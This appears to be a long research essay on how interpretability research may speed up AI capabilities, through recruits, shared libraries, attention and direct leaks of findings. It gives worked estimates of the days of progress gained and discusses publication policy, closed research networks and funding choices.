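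The benefit to safety research is proportionally larger because the field is smaller. If half the use in the first case serves safety research, the libraries add the equivalent of 30 people to a field of perhaps 3,000, or 1%. Every input except the number of stars is a guess, and an hour saved by a student contributes less to AI progress than an hour saved at a frontier lab. Still, few plausible numbers would make the libraries important to the overall pace of capabilities research.

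The counterfactual share is probably lower for software than for released components. An engineer who can't find a library can write some hooks, or have a coding agent write them. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to generate adapters for new architectures. Training a full set of autoencoders takes a lot of computation even with an agent's help, so withholding those would delay outsiders longer than withholding software would.

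### Is a faster world with better tools safer?

In the April 2023 debate on publishing interpretability research, a participant called 1a3orn accepted that open tools would probably increase capabilities but still defended them. 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they think of interpretability as a theory that someone will solve with one big insight, when it is also a technology, and technologies improve through use. Cars and guns went through thousands of small changes, and PyTorch got better because thousands of people complained, fixed a line of documentation or rewrote a component. 1a3orn would prefer a world five years on in which capabilities were six months further ahead, but everyone could easily look inside their models and did so to improve them, to a world with neither the tools nor the speedup.

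The argument has four premises:

- Interpretability advances largely through tools that many people use and improve.
- Within about five years, openness will produce tools good enough that developers routinely look inside their models.
- The cost is about six months of extra capabilities progress.
- Being able to inspect models is worth more than those six months.

The history of TransformerLens is good evidence that tools improve through use. In Meyer's first month, about 20 people contributed around 30 changes, and years of complaints about missing models led to the redesign in version 3.0. But the redesign took more than a year of work, and Larson gives Meyer most of the credit, so small changes by many users were only part of the reason the library improved.

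Wide use has also shown that some methods don't work well. The 2026 survey of sparse autoencoders cites one paper titled "Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers" and another that questions whether autoencoders are useful at all. Outsiders need the tools to do this kind of checking. But even with wide use, sparse autoencoders have not yet become the reliable inspection tool that 1a3orn had in mind, and some of the most promising newer methods, such as Anthropic's technique for turning activations into sentences, came from inside a lab.

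More than three years after the prediction, people can easily inspect thousands of open models, and the Qwen team uses interpretability to improve its models, much as 1a3orn hoped. But outsiders cannot look inside Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, because open libraries need access to the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that companies could let outsiders inspect their models while keeping the weights secret, and encourage them to do so. For now, the labs inspect the strongest closed models mainly with their own tools.

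1a3orn's figure of six months looks far too high for the libraries alone. If they add 0.03% to capabilities research, and progress is proportional to the work done, five years of use brings AI forward by about half a day. If they add 0.75%, it comes about two weeks sooner. 1a3orn was probably thinking of everything that interpretability tools might reveal, including direct leaks such as the pruning score. Those leaks could bring AI forward by more, since their effect doesn't depend on how much programming time anyone saves.

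The hardest part to judge is whether inspection is worth six months. In late 2026 Anthropic announced a delay that Amodei called substantial, and six months is more than four times the minimum length of that delay. Another participant in the debate doubted that the understanding would last, arguing that interpretability gives people some slack and capabilities researchers use it up by building something more complicated. People may not understand a powerful system as a whole even if it is built from parts they understand.

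TransformerLens offers some evidence for this worry too. For years it was slow to support new models, and the hybrid designs that leading open models were adopting were among those version 3.0 handled worst at its release. Tools may need continual improvement just to show researchers as much about new models as they did about older ones. That supports 1a3orn's wish to have many people working on them, but it also makes the safety benefit of any one version temporary.

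The argument is therefore strongest for ordinary libraries, which add so little to capabilities that even a modest benefit to safety would justify them. It is weaker for a new method like the Jacobian lens, because it can reveal something about a model that an engineer could not have learned by spending another week on her own hooks.

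## Comparing the indirect channels with direct leaks

A recruit, a free library and a discovery about transformers affect AI progress in different ways, so comparing them requires a common unit. A convenient one is days of capabilities progress gained per year. If interpretability research speeds up the industry by two days a year, companies reach on December 29 the capabilities they would otherwise have reached on December 31.

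For any channel, the gain is

days gained per year = *Q* × *c* × *v* − *D*

*Q* is the quantity that interpretability contributes, such as people, hours of saved work or useful discoveries. *c* is the counterfactual share, the fraction of *Q* that would not exist without interpretability. *v* is the number of days of progress that each unit of *Q* adds, and *D* is the number of days lost to diversion.

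For people, the effect on speed is

*v* = 365 × *ε* × *w* / *L*

where *L* is the number of capabilities researchers, *ε* is the elasticity of progress to research labour, and *w* compares the recruit with an average researcher, after subtracting what the team's next choice would have contributed. With 20,000 researchers, an elasticity of 0.4 and an average recruit whom nobody would have replaced, *v* is 0.0073 days. One recruit brings AI forward by about ten and a half minutes a year.

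A discovery works differently, because everyone can use it at once. Suppose it lets a given amount of computing do what 10% more would have done before, and that efficiency triples every year anyway. Tripling is the same as improving by 10% about 11.5 times in a row, so one such step normally takes about 32 days. In general, a discovery that raises efficiency by a fraction *s*, when efficiency grows by a factor *r* each year, gains

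*v* = 365 × ln(1 + *s*) / ln *r*

### How much more researchers speed up progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If the elasticity is 0.4, adding 1% more researchers without adding computers speeds up progress by about 0.4%.

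One reason to expect less than 1% is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Another is that they duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory with twice the inputs can make twice the goods, but two teams that find the same algorithm achieve little more than one would.

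One way to estimate the elasticity is from company spending. If salaries make up 40% of a lab's research budget, hiring 1% more people costs 0.4% of the budget. A lab that spends well should get as much from that hiring as from spending the same sum on chips, or it would buy chips instead. Cunningham and colleagues show that under these conditions an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives a labour share of 41%.

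These shares probably overstate the effect of a new recruit. They measure research effort, and because some work is duplicated, 1% more effort yields less than 1% more progress. They are also out of date. According to Cunningham and colleagues, frontier labs' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's salary bill doubled and its research compute bill tripled in each of the two years after 2024, the labour share would have fallen to 24%. AI systems also do more of the work now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

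Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a direct guess of 0.55 for the elasticity and treats anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. But this is the effect of making existing employees faster, which Redwood Research considers much more useful than hiring more people. If doubling the headcount is only as useful as making everyone 41% faster (a factor of the square root of two), the elasticity for headcount is about 0.28.

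Redwood Research also quotes an estimate from Anthropic, whose staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain. If a fortyfold gain only doubles progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to productivity is about 0.19. Redwood Research thinks a gain of about fivefold would be enough, and suspects the staff survey was too vague to support such a calculation.

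The elasticity could be close to zero. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic research in their main model. When they add human labour, halving compute growth still slows growth in the length of tasks AI can complete by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. So continued hiring would make up for little of the missing compute.

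How much an extra researcher adds depends on whether people can substitute for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model labour and computing as anything from strong complements to good substitutes. If they are strong complements, one more researcher at a lab short of chips adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitutability inconclusive. An elasticity of 0.4 is therefore defensible, but probably somewhat high for new recruits in late 2026.

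### How much time a gain in efficiency saves

The value of a leak depends on how fast efficiency improves without it. Published estimates of that rate differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds training data and model size fixed and finds about 1.6-fold progress a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, giving most weight to the cost of running a model rather than training it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looks at the models with the best algorithms at each date and finds about ninefold progress, with estimates ranging from 3-fold to 40-fold.

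Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Matching an existing level is easier than reaching a new one.

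| Source | Yearly growth in efficiency | Days gained from a 10% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 74 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 38 |
| 2024 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 3× | 32 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 9× | 16 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 15 |
| MIRI | 60× | 8.5 |

The faster the field moves, the less a given leak matters, because engineers would soon have made an equal gain some other way. Threefold a year is a reasonable cautious choice for the rate of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates, including Amodei's, that range from about threefold to fourfold a year.

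A leak may also save more in a large model than in a small one, or less. According to Epoch AI, one experiment found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older LSTM network with a small computing budget, and 26 times as efficient with a budget 30 times larger. Anyone who judged the transformer by the smaller test would have badly underestimated it. For Hyena, the small-model result was too favorable. Its 20% saving would have been worth about 74 days if it had held up in the largest models and leading labs had adopted it. No leading lab did, so the actual gain was probably close to zero.

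### A worked example with invented numbers

In the following example, the elasticity is 0.4, efficiency triples each year, and there are 20,000 capabilities researchers. The workforce figure and all the inputs for the individual channels are invented.

**Talent.** Suppose 220 people who entered AI through interpretability now do capabilities work, and a fifth of them would not otherwise be doing it. Interpretability has then added 44 researchers, or 0.22% of the workforce. If the elasticity of progress with respect to workforce size is 0.4, progress is 0.088% faster, a gain of 0.32 days a year.

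**Tools.** If 1,000 capabilities engineers each saved 40 hours a year by using interpretability software instead of the next-best option, together they would save 40,000 hours a year, or 20 years of full-time work. That would advance capabilities research by about 0.15 days.

**Attention.** Suppose interpretability's reputation raises spending on capabilities research by 0.05%, and labs spread the money over people and chips. Redwood Research assumes that if staff speed and computing supply both rise by some factor, algorithmic progress rises by the same factor. The gain would then be about 0.18 days. The true gain would be smaller, because money buys more people rather than faster ones.

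For direct leaks, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an interpretability finding makes frontier training 10% more efficient. The gain would be 32 days, so the expected gain is 0.63 days per year.

The total is about 1.3 days of algorithmic progress a year, half of it from leaks. Redwood Research guesses that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs instead, so the figures for talent, tools and leaks would each be about a third smaller as a share of all AI progress.

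The talent figure turns negative if interpretability draws enough people away from capabilities research. Suppose 1,000 people work on interpretability and 10% of them would otherwise have done capabilities research. The field has then added 44 capabilities researchers and removed 100, a net loss of 56, which slows progress by 0.41 days a year. The break-even rate is 4.4%. At 2.6%, a plausible rate for MATS, interpretability still speeds up progress by 0.13 days a year.

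Shared tools can also waste engineers' time, which offsets the savings in the tooling figure. If an engineer spends a week examining a model's activations and finds nothing useful, the 40 hours lost cancel out the 40 hours another engineer saved.

### Which inputs decide the ranking

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. All figures are expected days gained per year.

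| Change to the example | Talent | Tools | Attention | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Elasticity of 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 capabilities researchers | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 60% of the 220 recruits due to interpretability | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 100 researchers diverted | −0.41 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
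| Spending on capabilities research up 1% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 3.65 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.5% yearly chance of a leak | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| The leak doubles efficiency | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 4.61 |

The elasticity matters little to this comparison, although it is what economists argue about most. It changes talent and tools by the same proportion, so it cannot change which is larger. Talent would overtake leaks only if the elasticity reached 0.79, which is above the top of Redwood Research's range even for faster work.

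The general rate of progress matters more to the comparison. If efficiency grows about ninefold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate for the best algorithms, spillover through talent is nearly equal to spillover through direct leaks.

But the ranking depends mainly on three numbers that nobody has measured: how likely a large leak is, how many recruits and diverted researchers would otherwise have worked on capabilities, and how much interpretability affects spending. Reasonable estimates of the first and third could differ tenfold, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the second makes the talent channel positive or negative. Attention is the hardest channel to rank, because a spending increase of only 0.17% would make its effect as large as that of leaks, yet there is little evidence that interpretability changes spending at all.

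The tooling channel could rank first only if several inputs changed together. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt that it would. In this forecasting model, faster coding helps a lab less as computing for experiments becomes the bottleneck, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, matters more. A shared library mostly saves coding time, whereas an interpretability finding that helps an engineer choose experiments is a direct leak.

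### What a single total hides

Leaks contribute twice as much as the talent channel on average, but the talent channel contributes more in most decades. If the chance of a leak is 2% per year, there is an 82% probability that a decade passes without one. In those decades, the talent channel still contributes about 3.2 days. In the other decades, leaks contribute at least 32 days.

Leaks also vary in size, and the history of efficiency gains suggests that a few discoveries account for most of the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. If leaks follow this pattern, most will have almost no value and the average will depend on rare, large ones.

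The post that opened the April 2023 debate on publishing interpretability research raised one possible exception, that a breakthrough in understanding *superposition* (the packing of more concepts into a network than it has neurons) could make transformers ten times as efficient. At threefold yearly progress, that would equal about 2.1 years of progress. A one-in-a-thousand chance of it each year would add 0.77 expected days, more than all the leaks counted in the worked example. The talent channel has rare exceptions too, but even a recruit worth 200 average researchers would add only about a day and a half a year.

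The channels also differ in how quickly they affect capabilities research. H3 appeared in the same year as the study of induction heads that helped inspire it, and a library saves time as soon as someone installs it. A student may need several years to get from an interpretability course to a pretraining team. Her effect on the speed of capabilities research halves if its workforce doubles in that time.

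A gain may not last. In the growth model that Tadepalli uses, ideas get harder to find, and companies keep up the pace by adding researchers. Tadepalli estimates that research labour grows about 2.4-fold a year. If a leak saved companies 32 days of research, the larger workforce a year later could do the same research in about 13 days, assuming nobody duplicated work, so the lead would shrink to 13 days. If AI systems instead improved themselves with a fixed number of people and chips, the next advance would depend only on how good AI already was, and the lead would remain 32 days.

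The flow of people is much easier to reverse than the spread of an idea. A training programme can change whom it admits, and a researcher who joined a capabilities team can return to safety research, but nobody can withdraw a published finding once engineers have read it. A software release is partly reversible, because its maintainers can stop updating it but cannot delete other people's copies. An attention effect may reverse by itself if investors lose interest, though any data centres they paid for will remain.

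Hiring is the easiest effect to observe, because recruits have job titles and public profiles. Direct leaks are visible only when engineers publish their work and cite what inspired it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A company that found a way to save a tenth of that, almost $4 billion a year, would hardly want to explain it to competitors. Public evidence is therefore biased towards the talent channel. It contains almost nothing about attention, because investors' reasons leave no comparable trace.

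The unit also doesn't measure who gains an advantage. A recruit helps the lab that hires her, and a secret leak helps one company. A published leak helps followers as well as leaders, so it may narrow the gap between them more than it speeds up the next record. Open tools mostly help students and smaller companies, but the worked example's figure of 0.15 days isn't discounted for that.

### Do leaks grow with understanding, and the rest with fame?

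If interpretability improves, direct leaks may come to matter more relative to the indirect channels. An engineer can use a finding only if it is correct and tells her something new about the model, so better understanding should produce more leaks and larger ones. The indirect channels depend more on how many people join the field or hear of it, and a mistaken theory can attract students and reporters as well as a correct one can. On this argument, leaks would be the main channel for a small field that understood networks deeply, but not for a large, famous field that understood little.

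One participant in the April 2023 debate said that aligning AI properly would probably require understanding language models deeply enough to write one by hand, without any training, that was about as good as GPT-2. The participant expected such understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because engineers had found today's architectures mostly by guesswork and were unlikely to be near the limit of what the hardware allows.

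The history of the field partly supports the argument. Interpretability was most popular among MATS fellows in the winter of 2023–24, just before two disappointing years for its methods, so newcomers were not responding to how well it worked. Practical uses in model development, such as those at Anthropic and Qwen, became more common in 2026, when the tools had improved.

H3 and Hyena, the best-documented leaks, came from the early years, when researchers understood much less. Their designers needed only a simple test of recall. Understanding has improved in the four years since, leading to repairs and modest savings, but to no publicly known leak that clearly surpasses those two. Either the relationship between understanding and leaks is weak, or the larger leaks are inside companies, or understanding has to pass some threshold before it helps much with design. If there is a threshold, we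 can't reliably predict later leaks from the small ones of the past.

Understanding networks might also improve efficiency less than the participant feared. Another contributor to the debate observed that most techniques for making a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, suggest that overlapping concepts in the same neurons may help performance because it lets a model represent more concepts with limited computing. A network that kept every concept separate might be easier to interpret but need more computing. Engineers who understood exactly how networks overlap concepts could perhaps improve the process, but they could also discover that training already does it well.

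The two kinds of growth are hard to separate. Success brings fame, as the reception of Cammarata's essay showed. A larger field has more people who might find something useful by chance, and more engineers reading its papers. Better methods also make interpretability researchers more valuable to a pretraining team, which raises *w* in the talent formula. The argument is right that the indirect channels can grow without any improvement in understanding, but it is less convincing as a forecast that they will stay the same size while leaks grow.

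### Few leaks, and a very large industry

People who think the indirect channels dominate can point to how few direct leaks there have been. Since interpretability became prominent after 2020, nobody has shown that one of its findings made leading models even 10% cheaper to train. Over the same period, its courses and fellowships have trained hundreds of people, some of whom demonstrably work on capabilities.

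But six years is a short time to look for rare events. With a 2% chance each year, the probability of seeing no large leak in six years is 89%. Even with a 10% chance, it is 53%. At the usual 5% significance level, six years without a large leak rules out only yearly chances above about 39%. So the record is strong evidence that large leaks are not routine, but it is consistent with leaks being the most important channel on average. It also omits any leak that a company kept secret. Of the many visible recruits, only those who would not have been recruited anyway count as an effect of interpretability research.

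Others think indirect spillover is negligible, because capabilities research already has far more people and money than interpretability could add. A workforce of 20,000 growing at the rate Tadepalli estimates gains about 47 people a day, so the 44 recruits in the worked example amount to less than one day's hiring. This is a good argument for talent and tools, and it becomes stronger every year that the industry grows faster than interpretability.

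An extra researcher matters less in a large industry because she is a smaller part of it, but the effect of a leaked discovery isn't diluted this way. If the discovery makes training 10% more efficient, it does so for every lab that adopts it, however many people and chips the lab has. A larger industry would probably have made the same discovery sooner by itself, so the leak would save it less time. But each percentage point of efficiency is also worth more money to a larger industry, and it has more engineers searching interpretability papers for ideas.

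## Whether and how to act on indirect effects

Neel Nanda thinks researchers should mostly not try to track indirect effects. In the April 2023 debate on publishing interpretability research, he thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without improving anyone's understanding of them. But he considered worrying about indirect acceleration, for instance through growing the field, "too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile". He cared more about which projects people choose and what the field admires. He argued that if publishing a piece of research would do harm, its author should probably have worked on something else.

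Nanda also counted fundamental insights that others later build on as indirect effects. These include some direct leaks, such as H3, which people can sometimes trace. His argument is more plausible for recruitment and publicity, which are much harder to trace.

### Does being hard to measure make an effect safe to ignore?

An effect can be hard to measure and still be large, so Nanda also has to assume that these effects are small compared with the benefits. He seems to believe this. When someone suggested that his research on grokking might eventually improve capabilities, he replied that any such effect would probably be diffuse and extremely hard to model. He still judged that the benefits for alignment, which he called minor to moderate, strongly outweighed it. That judgment makes sense only if he has some idea of how big the effect could be.

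His case for openness also relies on indirect benefits. He wants a large field with serious effort from academia, and publishing helps by attracting people and giving them results to build on. These benefits are as hard to trace as the harms. Anyone who counts the recruits that publication brings to safety research should also count those it brings to capabilities research.

A rough estimate supports Nanda's view that a newcomer working alone should worry much less. Suppose she has a 10% chance of spending five years in capabilities research, and an even chance that she would have done so anyway. Under the invented figures in the comparison of channels, an average recruit brings AI forward by about ten and a half minutes for each year of work, so she would bring it forward by an expected 2.6 minutes. If 3,000 people work on safety, each loses 2.6 minutes, or about five and a half days of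 one person's work in total. If she spends two weeks agonising about spillover, safety research loses more than that, even if her time is worth only half as much as theirs.

The researcher also has a better idea than any funder of what she would otherwise do. That knowledge is most useful when a pretraining team offers her a job, which is a much bigger decision than choosing a first project.

Maintainers of interpretability libraries have little reason to worry about spillover, because the libraries probably add little to capabilities research. But a user survey could help with harder decisions, such as whether to distribute trained autoencoders or software for a new method like the Jacobian lens.

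Nanda aimed his advice at researchers, and it does not apply to funders. If a funder supports 500 such newcomers, the expected loss is about seven and a half years of safety research. A funder can also pay someone to collect data, and considering the question is unlikely to stop a funder from acting.

### What Nanda has said since

In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda argued that safety work that doesn't advance capabilities a bit is probably bad safety work. He reasoned that safety research aims to make models do what people want, and customers pay for that. He would ask whether the work "differentially" advances safety, meaning it helps safety more than it helps general capabilities. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested companies might then do such work anyway. Nanda replied that they tend to fix problems in a hurry with standard methods, such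 as adding training examples, which he did not expect to work for deception.

This is a better test than asking whether research helps capabilities at all, but it is hard to apply to the talent channel without the tracking that Nanda called too hard. It is easier to find out where people went. Wiblin said in the interview that Nanda had mentored about 50 people, and thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. At least one of Nanda's former fellows, Arthur Conmy, works on safety at one of these companies. He was running a Google DeepMind team that turns interpretability research into tools for its products.

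Nanda prefers to influence the field's culture, which is itself an indirect effect. If interpretability researchers admire understanding more than performance, fewer of them may want to join a pretraining team. But nobody has measured this, and culture gets harder to influence as a field grows. Wiblin says interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

In 2023, Nanda did not want a field whose goal was "to make a number go up". His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* now recommends checking progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real goal. The two positions can be consistent, since a proxy task can measure how well a method detects lying. The team also reports that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to other important problems. Some would presumably transfer to capabilities research too, though one interpretability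 researcher doubted that the field had taught them much about training or fine-tuning language models.

Nanda treats uncertainty differently when an experiment can reduce it. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, from February 2026, he says he does not know whether using interpretability to train frontier models would do more good than harm, but that it would be a clear mistake not to do the research to find out. He would expect to learn something useful about safety even if someone attempted pure capabilities research in this area. Researchers can test whether a probe still works after training, but they cannot run a laboratory experiment to show what a graduate would have done without a course. Surveys and admission lotteries could still reduce that uncertainty, so by the same reasoning somebody should try them.

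### Soares's closed network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements before they understood AI well enough to prevent a disaster, so he thought they would have to start working in private before then. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance the frontier.

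The plan depends on knowing when to stop sharing research openly. One commenter suggested doing so "once it feels like you're really getting somewhere", with confidentiality agreements and a central list of trusted people. But a participant in the April 2023 debate expected that researchers would often learn only years after publication whether an insight had helped capabilities more than alignment. Researchers who wait for a clear sign may therefore stop too late, but stopping early gives up the benefits of openness, perhaps to withhold results that would have been harmless. The danger could also rise without any progress in interpretability. As models get more expensive, engineers can afford less trial and error, and another commenter reported a suggestion that they might then turn to interpretability research for ideas.

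Soares wanted the community to be large, and large groups find it hard to keep secrets. If each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking something, a network of 20 people has an 18% chance of a leak in a year, and a network of 200 has an 87% chance. Members would also change jobs. If a tenth of the 200 eventually joined capabilities teams, as perhaps a tenth of MATS alumni have, 20 people would take the network's private results with them. They might intend to keep their promise of secrecy, but an engineer can hardly forget how a transformer works while designing a new one. So a closed network can prevent leaks only if it also limits its members' moves to other jobs.

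Many leading interpretability researchers work for companies that build frontier models. A network that excluded them would lose the people who can examine the strongest closed models. If it included them, they might have to withhold results from their own employers.

A more limited form of secrecy already exists. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire was holding back some results from its work on training, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. If the company published every step except the last, and then found at the last step that the method was dangerous, it would have no "line of retreat". Outsiders cannot tell how much of this secrecy is for safety.

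The participant who had compared seeking prestige to drinking from a poisoned well proposed an easier option, which was to hold research workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite, instead of seeking broad publicity. This would reduce spillover through attention while still letting researchers meet and recruit, but it would also favour people who already have the right contacts. When someone asked how a trusted group could work across organisations, the participant admitted that they had mostly meant a single research group and had no better answer for people working independently.

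### What secrecy costs

Soares conceded that closing the field would slow research and hinder its growth. Hobbhahn and Chan, who opened the April 2023 debate, gave some of the reasons. Researchers who know they will publish take more care to explain and check their findings, and readers can point out what they missed. Cammarata's essay drew criticism of this kind quickly because it was public. Tools would also improve more slowly in a closed group, because they would lose the wide use that 1a3orn described as improving them.

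Secrecy would also reduce recruitment. Newcomers rarely receive private documents, and without publications they have trouble showing employers what they can do. One participant in the debate thought that a field that stopped publishing would look suspicious to outsiders and deter researchers who want a community. If open interpretability research brings in several safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, losing recruits does more harm than good by most published break-even ratios.

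A commenter on Soares's post argued that the people most willing to stop sharing their work are those who worry about AI. If they do, the fastest progress will come from people who prefer to share and who think more capable AI will be aligned automatically.

These arguments are compatible with keeping an occasional result private. They count against keeping all interpretability research private before anyone has a result worth hiding, a policy Soares did not propose.

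### The available measures

Hobbhahn and Chan described four levels of publication. A private document goes to a few trusted people. A post on an alignment forum is public but probably reaches the highest share of readers who care about safety. A preprint is the minimum for academic recognition, and a paper at a leading conference reaches a wider and more mixed audience. The order is only approximate, since a forum post can go viral. They advised sharing fundamental insights into how networks work with a small circle first, since a researcher can widen the audience later but cannot take a result back. They advised worrying much less about detection methods or the discovery of one more circuit.

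| Measure | Main channel affected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing to a smaller audience | Direct leaks | Less feedback and less credit for the researcher |
| Invited workshops | Attention | Favours people with contacts |
| Stipends below industry pay | Talent | Loses some engineers the programme could have diverted |
| Required safety background | Talent | Loses people who might have become interested in safety |
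| Targeted advertising | Talent and attention | Fewer and less varied applicants |
| Tracking careers | None directly, but it improves decisions about talent | Staff time, and graduates' patience |
| Restrictive software licences | Tools | Deters honest users and is hard to enforce |
| Staged release of trained components | Tools and some leaks | Delays students and independent researchers |

MATS described its entry barriers in 2023. Its grants paid far less than the typical fellow could earn in an industry internship, though well above comparable academic pay. It also expected applicants to engage seriously with difficult questions about AI safety and to know as much as someone who had taken an introductory course on it.

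These barriers deter different people. Low pay deters engineers more than PhD students, many of whom would get a raise from the grant. The required reading keeps out people who have never thought about safety, but an ambitious applicant with any motive could finish it in a few weeks. Targeted advertising costs little, and a growing programme can easily drop it. In 2023 MATS advertised more widely, including on YouTube and TikTok through Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos. It expected somewhat weaker applicants on average, but had not yet seen a large influx from these sources.

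One month into the programme, MATS also required fellows to submit a plan stating which danger their project addressed and how the work would help. This is an easy way to encourage the culture Nanda wants, though it cannot stop fellows from changing careers later.

In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex complained that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs and use those jobs as a flawed proxy for reducing risk. For career tracking to be useful, programmes should instead record what each graduate works on and what their next-best option was.

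A study needs about 430 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% of graduates doing capabilities work and 5% of a comparison group. A graduate group of that size would include nearly every fellow MATS has trained. A funder who supports several programmes could combine their data.

Restrictive licences are probably the weakest measure. A library's maintainer could forbid its use in capabilities research, but could not enforce the rule without seeing what companies do internally. People could also keep using the last version under the old licence or have a coding agent write a replacement. The rule would also be hard to word, since a repair like Anthropic's to Claude Opus 4.6 can improve a product and also be something researchers can learn from about training.

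Staged release makes more sense for trained components, which are expensive to reproduce. An organisation could give a new set of autoencoders to known safety researchers for six months before publishing it. Or it could keep the files and let people run experiments on its servers, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does with models. The organisation could then withdraw access if necessary. But it would have to pay for the servers, and users would have to trust it with their unpublished experiments.

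### Why withholding a paper barely affects the talent channel

If Anthropic had kept its 2022 study of induction heads private, the designers of H3 and Hyena might have chosen different tests, and Potts would have had fewer improvements to credit to interpretability. But Anthropic's researchers would have been just as employable by a pretraining team. Students who took up interpretability that year would have read other papers, and courses would still have taught them to program transformers.

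In the worked example, recruits to capabilities work bring AI forward by 0.32 days a year. If a single paper accounts for 1% of the field's recruits, withholding it prevents less than five minutes of that speedup a year. If the same paper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making frontier training 10% more efficient, withholding it prevents an expected speedup of about 46 minutes. So there may be a case for withholding a particular paper because of what it contains, but hardly ever because of whom it might recruit. A famous paper could be an exception, since it may attract far more than 1% of recruits.

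Withholding research could even increase talent spillover. A young researcher who cannot publish her best work has less to show a university or a safety organisation. A frontier lab can test her skills in an interview and may not mind the missing publications, because many of its own staff cannot publish their best work either.

### A funder with a million dollars

In this example, all the inputs are invented. A funder can spend $1 million on an open bootcamp, a selective fellowship or software. The bootcamp costs $5,000 per person and trains 200 people. Thirty go into safety, 15 of them because of the bootcamp. Forty go into capabilities, 16 of them because of the bootcamp. The bootcamp also diverts three people from capabilities to safety, so it adds a net 13 people to capabilities.

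The fellowship costs $50,000 per person and trains 20 people. Sixteen go into safety. Four of them would not have done so without the fellowship, and one of those four would have gone into capabilities instead. Two other fellows go into capabilities, each with a 20% chance of being there because of the fellowship. The expected net effect is 0.6 fewer people in capabilities.

Everyone stays in their field for five years. For two years, the software grant adds a tenth to the time that existing libraries save. On the earlier estimate for libraries, this is equivalent to three extra safety researchers and 0.3 extra capabilities researchers over that period.

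The last three rows of the table show the net benefit in years of safety research. It is calculated by dividing the years added to capabilities by the break-even ratio and subtracting the result from the years added to safety.

| | Open bootcamp | Selective fellowship | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years added to safety research | 75 | 20 | 6 |
| Years added to capabilities research | 65 | −3 | 0.6 |
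| Net benefit if the ratio is 10 | 68.5 | 20.3 | 5.9 |
| Net benefit if the ratio is 5 | 62 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Net benefit if the ratio is 1 | 10 | 23 | 5.4 |

If the ratio is between 5 and 10, as Kidd guesses, the bootcamp is much better than the fellowship, even though it adds 13 people to capabilities and the fellowship adds none. The fellowship is better only if the ratio is below about 1.2. A funder who considered only spillover would choose the fellowship and give up most of the benefit.

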